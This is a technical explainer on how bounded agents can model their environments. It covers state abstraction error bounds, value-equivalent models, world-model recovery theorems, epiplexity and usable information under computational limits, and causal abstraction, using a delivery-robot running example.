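Planning can fail even when all the merged states have the same best action. Suppose the robot can go left or right at a junction, and recharging is the best action in either room but is worth 10 in the left room and 2 in the right. A model that merges the rooms gives both the average value, 6, so the robot goes right if that route is slightly shorter. The merged model can represent the best policy, but the robot can't find that policy by planning with it.

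A change of goal does the least harm to an abstraction that preserves the full dynamics. A robot with a correct model of how it moves between rooms can plan for any new reward that depends only on the room. It can't plan to switch off lights, because its model merges lit and dark rooms. An abstraction based on optimal action values can fail even when the new goal concerns only rooms. Two corridors may be equally good starting points for reaching the post room, so the robot merges them. If someone then moves the parcels next to one corridor, the robot can't tell which corridor is closer. A robot that merges all the places where turning left is best keeps even less information that it can reuse for a new goal.

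An agent that knows what kinds of task to expect can choose in advance which variables to keep. In Walsh and colleagues' method, the agent solves a sample of tasks and keeps every variable that any of the solutions needs. With a large enough sample, the guarantees in the first four rows carry over to new tasks from the same source. The agent may still lack a variable it needs if the sample was small or the new task is unusual.

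### The cost of an imperfect merge

Few real states meet any of these conditions exactly. In the four-state example the coarse model's reward is wrong by at most 0.1 a step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value for a fixed policy that ignores the lights is therefore wrong by at most

$$0.1\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\ldots)=\frac{0.1}{1-0.9}=1$$

The error can be this large when the lights never change. Staying in the post room is then worth 10 in the light and 8 in the dark, but the coarse model gives 9 for both, an error of 1. If the lights are on or off at random each minute, the true values are 9.1 and 8.9, so the error is only 0.1.

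Wrong transition probabilities can do more damage. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest reward error and $\varepsilon_P$ the largest total difference between the true and modelled probabilities of the next merged state. A total difference of $\varepsilon_P$ means that the model puts at most $\varepsilon_P/2$ of the probability in the wrong place. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, misplaced probability can cost at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the difference between the best and worst possible futures. The error can recur at every step, so the value of a fixed policy is wrong by at most

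$$\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

An agent that follows the policy that scores best in its coarse model can lose up to twice this much compared with the truly best policy, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one. Cevher's lecture course *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* gives this doubled bound.

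Suppose the robot's attempts to leave the corridor always succeed in the light but fail 20% of the time in the dark. In the coarse model they fail 10% of the time, so $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.2, and the bound on the error in a fixed policy's value rises from 1 to 10. The bound is useless here because 10 is the most the robot could ever earn. For the policy of going to the post room and staying there, the actual error is still at most 1, since the robot makes the trip only once. Planning with the coarse model also produces the best policy, so the robot loses no value by using it.

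Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add the error that comes from having little data. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\varepsilon_R+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}\varepsilon_P}{2(1-\gamma)}+\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|\bar S||A|}{\alpha}}\right)$$

where $|\bar S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of merged states and actions, and $n$ is the smallest number of observations for any pair of them. The last term shrinks as data accumulate, while the others stay the same.

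If moves in the example always succeed and observations are spread evenly over states and actions, then with $\alpha=0.05$ the bound favours the two-state model until the robot has about 26,000 observations, even though the four-state model is exact. This figure is only a rough guide, because the bound on the loss at that point is 59 and the robot cannot lose more than 10. Jiang and colleagues propose that the agent choose between models by testing whether the finer one would change the coarse one's action values by more than sampling noise explains. They prove that the loss bound for the selected model is close to the bound for the better candidate, up to a factor proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, even if neither model is exact.

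### Keeping only what affects value

An agent can also simplify its predictions without merging states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation at the heart of planning, which works out a state's value from the values of the states that may follow it:

$$(T_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

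Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they produce the same Bellman update for every pair of a policy and a function from those sets.

A value-equivalent model can be completely wrong about what will happen. Suppose a lift always takes the robot to the second floor, but the robot's model predicts the first or third floor with equal probability. If the three floors are worth 0, 5 and 10, the expected value of taking the lift is 5 under both the model and the truth, so the robot can plan equally well with either. But if someone moves the parcels so that the second floor is worth 10 and the others nothing, the true value of taking the lift is 10 and the model's is 0.

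Grimm and colleagues show that fewer models pass the test as the sets of policies and functions grow. When the sets include every policy and every function, only the true model passes. How much the agent has to know therefore depends on how varied its goals are.

Good forecasts of observations do not guarantee good plans. A central claim of *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) is that a summary of the past can preserve everything needed to predict future observations while losing distinctions that affect reward. For example, two parcels may look identical to the robot's camera although only one is urgent. Kim cites MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of a value-equivalent design. MuZero plans with a model trained to predict rewards, values and moves, but not to reproduce the screen or board.

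Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, ask how little an agent needs to know for a given level of performance. They use rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to find how far one can compress a message if some errors are acceptable. The agent is uncertain about its environment $E$ and wants a simplified version $\tilde E$. It fixes a tolerated loss $D$ and solves

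$$\min\ I(E;\tilde E)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[d(E,\tilde E)]\le D$$

Here $I(E;\tilde E)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the simplified version $\tilde E$ carries about the real environment $E$. The distortion $d$ measures the error in the agent's planning calculations when it uses $\tilde E$ in place of $E$.

Suppose a building has 100 doors, each permanently locked or unlocked with even odds, and the robot's routes use five of them. A complete description takes 100 bits, but the robot can plan perfectly with five. If each mistaken belief about those five doors delays it by a minute a day, and an average delay of 0.55 minutes a day is acceptable, it can be wrong about each door 11% of the time. By Shannon's formula, that level of accuracy requires half a bit per door, or 2.5 bits for all five.

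The agent that Arumugam and Van Roy analyse learns only the simplified environment. One part of their bound on its regret depends on the number of bits it has to learn, and another on the loss it tolerates. But the agent needs a prior over complete environments that includes the true one, and at each stage it draws a complete environment from its posterior before simplifying it. The method therefore reduces how much the agent has to learn but not how much it has to store or compute, which is a serious limitation for an agent smaller than its environment.

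### When the internal state is a poor summary

A robot that sees only part of the building cannot apply $\phi$ to the building's true state, because it does not know that state. It can only summarize its history, for example by remembering which room it is in and whether the last door it tried was open. Many histories lead to the same internal state, and what happens next may depend on which of them occurred.

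Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, proved that an agent can still learn to act reasonably well on such a summary in any environment. Their agent uses a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each internal state. It starts with high estimates so that it tries actions it knows little about. In the long run, its average reward per step falls short by at most a constant multiple of the summary's distortion, which is roughly the largest difference in an action's optimal value between two histories that the summary maps to the same internal state.

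The agent can match policies whose long-run average reward becomes apparent within a given evaluation time, and the longer it runs, the longer that evaluation time can be. The time it needs grows polynomially with the evaluation time and the number of internal states, but does not depend on the environment's complexity. A small robot can therefore learn to use its summary well without first learning about the whole building.

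The guarantee weakens as the summary gets worse, and it can be very pessimistic. In the four-state example with lights that change at random, the value of sorting differs by 0.2 between two histories that differ only in the current lighting. The guarantee then allows a shortfall of some multiple of 0.2 a minute, although the robot earns just as much if it ignores the lights. If the lights never change, the difference rises to 2, which is twice the most the robot can earn in a minute.

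### What a capable agent must know

Dong and colleagues' agent stores action values and makes no predictions about its surroundings, which raises the question of whether acting well requires a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) proves much less than its usual summary, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows that an agent must have a deterministic policy if it makes its environment as predictable as possible. That policy counts as a model in the theorem, even if it prescribes the same action in every state.

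Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result by asking what an outsider could learn from an agent's choices. They assume that the environment is a finite Markov process with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the state fully, and its policy is deterministic, giving one action for each history and goal. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. This condition bounds the agent's regret relative to the best possible policy.

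To apply the method to the fire door, suppose the door opens with probability $p$ each time the robot pushes it. Someone wants to find $p$ by looking only at the robot's choices.

1. Give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left now, then push the door on $n$ separate visits and have it open at most $k$ times. Or it can turn right now, then push the door on $n$ visits and have it open more than $k$ times.
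2. The robot can always get back to the door, so its success depends only on how often the door opens. If $X$ is the number of openings, its best chance is $P(X\le k)$ after turning left and $P(X>k)$ after turning right.
3. Repeat the question for each $k$ from 0 to $n$. An optimal robot turns right while $k$ is small and switches to left when $k$ reaches the median number of openings, which is close to $np$.
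4. Divide the value of $k$ at the switch by $n$ to get an estimate of $p$.

If $p$ is 0.7 and $n$ is 10, the door opens at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62. An optimal robot switches at seven, so the estimate is 0.7. The estimate requires only the first action of the robot's policy for each goal, so the robot doesn't have to make the visits.

A less capable robot gives a blurrier answer. With $\delta=0.5$, it may choose the worse option as long as that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore switch anywhere from six to eight, for an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, the error with $n$ visits is at most

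$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p=0.7$, 100 visits and $\delta=0.1$, this error bound is about 0.05. With $\delta=0.9$, the robot has to achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, and 1,000 visits give about the same accuracy. An agent that is competent at long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. For a nearly optimal agent and many visits, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt n+1/n$. Rare events are an exception. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, 100 visits and $\delta=0.1$ allow an error more than three times as large as $p$, so the robot may not need to know that the door ever opens.

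Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth the agents could handle. The experiment suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, though it covers only one small artificial setting.

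Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its choices give no useful bound on any transition probability. Such a short-horizon agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. A robot choosing between two ways of pushing a door makes the same choice whether they succeed 70% and 60% of the time or 7% and 6%.

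These results allow coarse models, because the theorem applies to agents that are competent at goals about every state. A robot that only has goals about rooms does not need to distinguish the positions of the chairs. If its movement between rooms is a Markov process, the theorem applies at the level of rooms, and its policy must contain the probabilities of getting from one room to another.

### Random choices and hidden states

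The theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the robot picks its actions at random, the outsider looks at which first action is more likely for each $k$. This works only if $\delta$ is below one half, because at one half the robot could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing. The error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but with larger constants. For $p=0.7$, 100 visits and $\delta=0.1$, the bound rises from about 0.05 to 0.07.

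The same bound holds when the robot sees only part of its environment, even if every state looks identical. But the goals have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door often enough. Wandering is therefore optimal after the first turn, which the robot must choose correctly based on $p$. The goals also refer to the true states, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities, and that the result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The theorem therefore does not establish what an agent with limited senses must know to achieve goals it can recognize.

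Cifuentes also found a more efficient set of questions for deterministic agents that see everything. The robot now chooses between having the door open $r$ times in a row and having it stay shut $s$ times in a row. An optimal robot picks the first if $p^r>(1-p)^s$. If it prefers the door opening three times to it staying shut once, but prefers it staying shut once to it opening four times, these two choices show that $p$ lies between about 0.68 and 0.72. With runs of length up to $n$, the error shrinks as $\log n/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The agent also needs a much narrower range of skills, because each of these goals has only two alternatives, while the original goals combine an exponentially growing number of sequences.

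### Whether the agent uses the model

An agent may not consult a model even if someone else can recover one from its policy. A robot could store a list of first turns for the fire door, one for each value of $k$. Anyone could work out $p$ by finding where in the list the first turn changes, but the robot would only be looking up answers. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes the information, not that the agent plans with it.

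Whether this counts as having a world model depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly, as any learned representation that captures aspects of the environment to support understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu adds that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. Kim requires an internal state that the agent updates to predict how the world will change, which rules out a list of turns.

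The agent's limited memory is the best reason to expect it to have more than a list of stored answers. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no bounded agent can store a separate answer for each. It has to compute its answers from something much smaller, and for the fire door the obvious candidate is an estimate of $p$. This doesn't prove that the robot has such an estimate, because the questions needed to recover $p$ are only a tiny part of all possible goals, and a robot that can answer them may be using a method that works only for those questions.

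One could alter the part of the agent that seems to represent the door and see whether its choices change accordingly across many goals. This would be better evidence that the agent uses that representation than any list of its choices would be. Richens and colleagues caution that using consistent responses to test for a world model risks circularity, because an agent that responds well to such changes must already have a causal model.

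A coarse model can score perfectly on its own test and still leave some causal questions open. A robot with such a model must know what its own actions do, so it cannot wrongly believe that pushing the fire door open turns on the corridor light. But when two things always change together, such as a light and a fan, transition probabilities generally do not reveal whether one causes the other. If an electrician rewires the building, the robot may have to find out.

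The theorem also implies that if an environment has too many independent transition probabilities for an agent to store even roughly, the agent cannot be competent at every long goal in it. An embedded agent is usually in this position, so it will do badly at some long goals, and its choice of coarse model helps determine which ones.

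## How limited computing power changes what can be learned from data

An agent may fail to model its environment because it has too little memory. Too little computing time can also cause this failure, even when the environment has a very short description.

### A million bits from a short seed

Suppose a security system in the robot's building locks or unlocks the store room every minute, following a sequence of a million bits. The sequence comes from a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random seed, here 128 bits, into a long output. The robot knows the program but not the seed.

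An observer with unlimited computing power could run the program on all $2^{128}$ seeds and discard every seed whose output doesn't match what the lock has done so far. After about 200 minutes, almost certainly only one seed would be left, and the observer could predict the lock for the rest of the two years. A computer that tried a trillion seeds a second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no polynomial-time test can tell its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. A test is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. With a secure generator, the lock's million outputs look like coin flips to the robot. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them.

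The two standard measures of information don't capture this. The Shannon entropy of a source is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs for its output, which is 128 here because the seed determines everything. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which is at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator. Both measures put the lock's sequence far below a million coin flips, although the robot can't tell them apart. They also give the coin flips the highest possible score, even though there is nothing to learn from them except that the coin is fair. (A robot that had the seed but hadn't yet run the program would be in a different position, since it would only be logically uncertain.)

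### Separating structure from noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, split the information in data into a part that a bounded observer can learn and a part that looks random to it. Let $X$ be random data and $T$ a time limit. Among all programs $P$ that can sample possible data and calculate its probability within the limit, they pick the one that minimizes a total description length:

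$$P^*=\arg\min_P\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]\Big\}$$

$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb E\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\Big]$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The length of the best program, $S_T$, is the epiplexity of the data, and that program's expected log loss, $H_T$, is the time-bounded entropy.

The sum is the length of a two-part code. The first part is the program, and the second is the data, encoded with short codewords for outcomes to which the program assigns high probability. If an agent averages over all these programs and gives each a prior weight of $2^{-|P|}$, the loss bound for Bayesian forecasts guarantees that its expected log loss is no larger than the sum.

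For a million flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a program that treats all sequences as equally likely might be 100 bits long and would encode the data in a million bits. A program that uses the 90% rate might be 200 bits long but would encode the data in only 469,000. The epiplexity is therefore about 200 bits and the time-bounded entropy 469,000. Both quantities are very small for a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails.

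Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, the generator's output has almost the maximum entropy $H_T$ and almost no structure $S_T$. If the output has $n$ bits and no fast test can tell it from coin flips with an advantage above $\varepsilon$, then $H_T$ is more than $n-2-n\varepsilon$ and $S_T$ is at most a constant plus $n\varepsilon$. With a million bits and an advantage of one in a billion, all but about two of the bits count as noise. The proof uses the fact that a program can give high probability to only a few strings, because its probabilities add up to one. So if a fast program gave high probability to the generator's outputs, checking for high probability would be a fast way to tell those outputs from coin flips, which contradicts the generator's security.

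This result averages over all possible seeds, but a short program for one particular output could contain its seed. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) measures particular outputs by their work-bounded complexity, which is the length of the shortest description that produces an output within a given amount of computing work. The lock's sequence has low work-bounded complexity because a short, fast program containing the seed can reproduce it, but it has high time-bounded entropy because it is hard to predict without the seed.

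### Measuring the structure

Nobody can search through all fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. Counting the bits needed to list the network's weights could greatly overstate this number, because a large network may have learned very little.

A quick method, prequential coding, adds up how far the network's loss on each new batch exceeds its final loss. If the losses are 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. Coin flips give an estimate of zero because the loss never falls, and a simple pattern gives a low estimate because the loss falls almost immediately. The method is a heuristic because the result is not a proven upper bound on the length of any program.

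*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower method that produces an actual code for the network. A student network proposes training examples by sampling from its own predictions, and a teacher network, usually trained on the real data, picks one. The code records only the index of each pick. Recording a pick takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions, so it takes almost none when the networks agree. Anyone with the code can replay the training and rebuild the student without the teacher. Finzi and colleagues found that the quick estimate was typically several times larger than the one from this method, but the two were well correlated. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that both take too much computation for a network to train on them directly.

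Finzi and colleagues trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most structure and images the least, and over 99% of the information in the images counted as noise. They also derived a formula for larger datasets from published learning curves. In the limit of unlimited computing, the formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure for a trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), or 3% of the total information. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, it gives about 5 billion bits, or 0.15%. These figures rest on the quick method and on extrapolation. Finzi and colleagues were able to prove only a much weaker result about high epiplexity. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length.

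### Three rules that fail for bounded observers

Finzi and colleagues use these measures to explain three paradoxes, in which a rule that holds for unbounded observers seems to contradict experience.

The generator turns 128 bits of time-bounded entropy into nearly a million, contrary to the first rule, that deterministic computation cannot create information. Computation can also create structure, as Finzi and colleagues showed with elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which one of 256 possible rules determines a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The programs for rules 15, 30 and 54 are almost identical and do the same amount of computation, but they produced different kinds of data. Rule 15 produced little structure or noise, and the networks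 soon learned it. Rule 30 produced as much noise as possible and no measurable structure. Rule 54 produced data with high epiplexity and some noise, and the networks kept improving as they got more computing power.

Another classical rule that can fail for a bounded observer is that the order of the data makes no difference to how much information it contains. For example, someone who sees two large primes can easily predict their product, but predicting the primes from the product is hard. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the position followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and with enough computing power, putting the position first gave both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With little computing power the difference disappeared, probably because the networks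 learned only surface patterns common to both orders.

The remaining paradox concerns the idea that a model trained to predict data can at best copy the process that produced it. The author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the last chapter has to infer the culprit from the clues. To test this, the researchers hid up to five of the 32 cells in a starting row and had networks predict the row after four steps of rule 30. The process that made the data only had to apply the rule and delete some cells, while the networks had to infer the missing cells. As more cells were hidden, epiplexity rose and the computing the networks needed grew exponentially, as if they were trying every combination.

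A bounded agent may therefore need a more complicated model than an unbounded one. In another experiment, networks predicted the row that rule 54 produces after 64 steps. Epiplexity rose with computing power for networks that predicted this row directly, probably because they learned more of the patterns that travel and collide in the rows. Above a certain amount of computing power, a network that wrote out 16 successive rows did better and epiplexity fell abruptly, apparently because the network could now apply the simple rule repeatedly. Sunehag describes such outputs as having high computational depth, meaning that producing them from a nearly shortest description takes a lot of computation. Producing them with less computation can require a much longer description.

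### Information that a particular observer can use

Epiplexity concerns the data as a whole, but an agent often wants to know how much one observation helps it predict one other thing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure this for an agent that can use only predictors from a class $\mathcal V$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=L_{\text{without }X}-L_{\text{with }X}$$

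Here $L_{\text{with }X}$ is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in the class can achieve for $Y$ given $X$, and $L_{\text{without }X}$ is the lowest achievable without $X$. The class must allow predictors to ignore $X$, so $L_{\text{without }X} - L_{\text{with }X}$ is never negative. If the class contains every possible predictor, this difference is Shannon's mutual information between $X$ and $Y$.

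Suppose two lights beside a door are each on half the time, independently, and the door is locked exactly when they differ. Together the lights carry one bit of Shannon information about the lock. A robot whose predictors can use only one light gets no usable information, because each light alone leaves the odds even. If someone adds a circuit that turns on a third light when the first two differ, the robot can use that light instead and gets one bit of usable information, although the circuit adds no Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain the enemy's plans but are almost useless until someone decrypts them.

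Usable information is an average, and single observations can mislead. A lamp that is right 90% of the time about a lock with even odds provides 0.53 bits on average. But each time the lamp is wrong, the robot's log loss is 2.3 bits higher than if it had ignored the lamp. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes how the value for a single case can be negative.

Xu and colleagues also prove that an agent can estimate usable information reliably from samples if the class of predictors isn't too rich. The error then typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, whereas Shannon information is hard to estimate for data with many variables. Finzi and colleagues object that this definition of usable information limits the time spent running a predictor but not the time spent finding it. Their own formal definition also leaves out the time spent finding it, but in their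 estimates they describe each network through its training, so that training time counts towards the limit.

### Forecasts that no affordable test can refute

A bounded agent could also judge a model by whether it can catch the model making a mistake. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, make this standard precise. Let $i$ be a case, such as a visit to a door, $o_i^*$ its real outcome and $\tilde o_i$ an outcome drawn at random using the model's forecast. The model passes if every test $A$ in a chosen class satisfies

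$$\Big|\Pr[A(i,o_i^*)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i)=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

The coin-watching agent that became sure of the 0.6 hypothesis would fail the test "did it land heads?" by 0.1, even though its log loss stayed within the bound. For the store room lock, a forecast of one half every minute passes every fast test, even though the seed already determines each outcome.

Dwork and colleagues show that if the tests can also see the forecasts, passing them is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. A forecaster is multicalibrated for a list of groups if it is approximately calibrated within each of them. Suppose the robot made 400 visits to fire doors and found this many open out of each 100:

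| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Upstairs | 90 | 10 |
| Downstairs | 10 | 90 |

A robot that forecasts one half for every visit is multicalibrated for the groups upstairs, downstairs, morning and afternoon, because the door was open on half the visits in each group. With the earlier travel times (two minutes if the door is open, eight if it is shut, five the long way round), this forecast gives both routes an expected time of five minutes. But trying the door upstairs saves 2.4 minutes on average in the morning and adds 2.4 in the afternoon.

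The test "upstairs, in the morning and open" exposes the problem because it comes out positive for 22.5% of real visits but only 12.5% of simulated ones. If the robot adds upstairs mornings to its list of groups, and its forecasts depend only on floor and time of day, multicalibration requires all four forecasts to be right. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on which groups the list includes. Even with a correct forecast of 90%, the robot doesn't know whether a particular door will be open on a particular morning, though a caretaker with a fixed plan might already have decided that.

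If the tests can't use the forecasts as input, they enforce only multi-accuracy, which requires the average forecast in each group to match the group's average true rate. With the original four groups, a robot could pass while forecasting 10% wherever the true rate is 90%, and 90% wherever it is 10%.

The most useful result for an agent smaller than its environment is that, if each test is a circuit of size $s$, some model of size at most a constant times $s/\varepsilon^2$ passes all of them, however complicated the environment is. This holds whether or not the tests take the model's forecasts for the sampled cases as input. If they can also query the model on other cases, or take its code as input, the size in Dwork and colleagues' construction grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^2$. Under plausible assumptions, no construction can keep the size polynomial in both $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

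These tests also can't show what would happen if the robot acted differently, because they use only observations. Both of the robot's false theories about the fire door and the corridor light would pass.

### Structure and usefulness

All these measures depend on the choice of observer. A different time limit, class of predictors or list of tests can change the result for the same data. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that a learner with more resources or better built-in assumptions can learn more about the same environment. Finzi and colleagues' estimates also depend on the type of network they used and how they trained it, though they expect large differences between datasets to remain when those choices change. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity measures how much structure is available in principle, not the resources an agent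 needs to learn it.

More structure doesn't guarantee better performance on a given task. After further training, the chess networks that had seen the final position first were better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but only as good at solving chess puzzles. Unlike the rate-distortion method for choosing a model, epiplexity does not depend on how errors affect the agent's plans, so for the delivery robot, an intricate carpet pattern has a higher epiplexity than the single bit that indicates whether the fire door is locked.

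Sunehag proposes judging stored results by how much they help an agent with later tasks, minus the work of building and maintaining them. For example, a chess program's table of solved endgames takes a lot of computing to build but saves work in every later game that reaches one of its positions. To apply this standard, an agent needs some idea of which tasks it will face.

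## Models at different levels of detail

An agent that can't foresee all its tasks has a reason to keep several models of the same thing. The delivery robot plans its route on a map of rooms, but it needs a finer map of the room it is in to get round a chair. Gases are the standard example. A litre of gas contains about $10^{22}$ particles (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*). Nobody can measure them all, and a model of every particle would be a clumsy way to answer questions about temperature and pressure. But a model with only temperature and pressure can't predict when smoke from one corner will reach a detector.

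According to MIRI, an agent with limited processing power has to use its less accurate models most of the time and decide when to switch to a more accurate one. Its models may also contradict each other. This can be harmless, since coarse models are only approximations, or a sign that one of the models needs revising. To tell which, the agent needs to know what it means for models at different levels of detail to agree.

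### Intervening and coarsening in either order

A causal model has an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of other variables and outside influences. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations with fixed values, as when someone sets a heater to two kilowatts whatever the thermostat would have done. Let $\tau$ be a function that turns detailed states into coarse ones, and $\omega$ a function that turns detailed interventions into coarse ones. The coarse model is a consistent causal abstraction of the detailed one if

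$$\tau\big(P_L^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big)=P_H^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}\quad\text{for every allowed intervention } i$$

where $P_L$ and $P_H$ are the distributions that the detailed and coarse models give after the intervention. The left side intervenes in the detailed model and then coarsens the result. The right side coarsens the intervention and applies it in the coarse model. When the two sides are equal, the operations commute. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) calls this a typical requirement for abstractions. Bisimulation, the strictest condition for merging states, asks much the same of an agent's own actions.

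Two heaters in neighbouring rooms give a case that commutes. Each kilowatt from heater A warms its own room by 3 degrees and the other by 1. Each kilowatt from heater B warms its own room by 2.5 degrees and the other by 1.5. The coarse model contains only the average power and the average temperature rise, and it predicts a rise of 4 degrees per kilowatt. With A at two kilowatts and B at zero, the rooms warm by 6 and 2 degrees. With the settings reversed, they warm by 3 and 5 degrees. The average power is one kilowatt and the average rise is 4 degrees in both cases, as the coarse model predicts. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that averaging works for any number of causes and effects, provided that the total effect is the same for every cause.

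When a model replaces two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, with their total, intervening and then simplifying can give a different result from simplifying and then intervening. Rubenstein and colleagues cite the consensus that LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Suppose 10 extra units of LDL add two percentage points to a patient's risk, and 10 extra units of HDL subtract two. A diet that raises LDL by 10 units and a diet that raises HDL by 10 units are the same intervention in a model that contains only total cholesterol. The model predicts the same effect for both diets, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Early diet experiments reached contradictory conclusions about total cholesterol.

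*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that, for one natural set of interventions, the model is invalid whether it says that total cholesterol causes heart disease or the reverse, even though the two are correlated. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) shows that an instruction to raise the total is incomplete, because it leads to a contradiction unless at least one component is free to change. If every available diet raised LDL and HDL in the same proportion, the total would be enough to predict what a diet does.

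### Interventions with no coarse counterpart

Whether two levels agree therefore depends on which interventions are allowed, and if the list is short enough, almost any two models will agree. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an extreme case in which no interventions are allowed, and two unrelated models, each certain to be in one particular state, count as exact abstractions of each other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require agreement under every possible distribution of outside influences, and they derive the translation of interventions from $\tau$ instead of letting the modeller choose it.

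Even then, some interventions have no translation. One of their examples describes an object by its velocity, height and mass, and a coarse model replaces these with kinetic and potential energy. Setting all three fixes both energies, but setting only the mass to 2 kg doesn't, because the energies also depend on velocity and height. Under their rule, this intervention translates to doing nothing, although it doubles both energies of a 1 kg object. The energy model is still useful if the list leaves out changes to mass alone. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that every nontrivial abstraction has some interventions of this kind, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes some of them as partial interventions on a coarse variable.

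A bounded agent can also use the list to decide when to switch models. It can use the coarse model for interventions on the list and a more detailed one for the rest. Exact abstractions can be chained, so an agent with models at many levels only has to check each model against the next.

Most useful coarse models agree only roughly with the detailed ones. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) measures the error as the largest gap between the two sides of the equation over all the interventions considered. If heater B stands by a draughty window and its effects add up to only 3.6 degrees per kilowatt, a coarse model that uses 3.8 for both heaters gets the average temperature wrong by at most 0.2 degrees, as long as neither heater exceeds two kilowatts.

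### Natural latents

Consistency is a test for a coarse model that someone has already proposed. It doesn't tell an agent which coarse variables to look for, or whether another agent's concepts match its own. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach both questions through two agents, Alice and Bob. They give the same probabilities to two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

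- **Mediation:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common.
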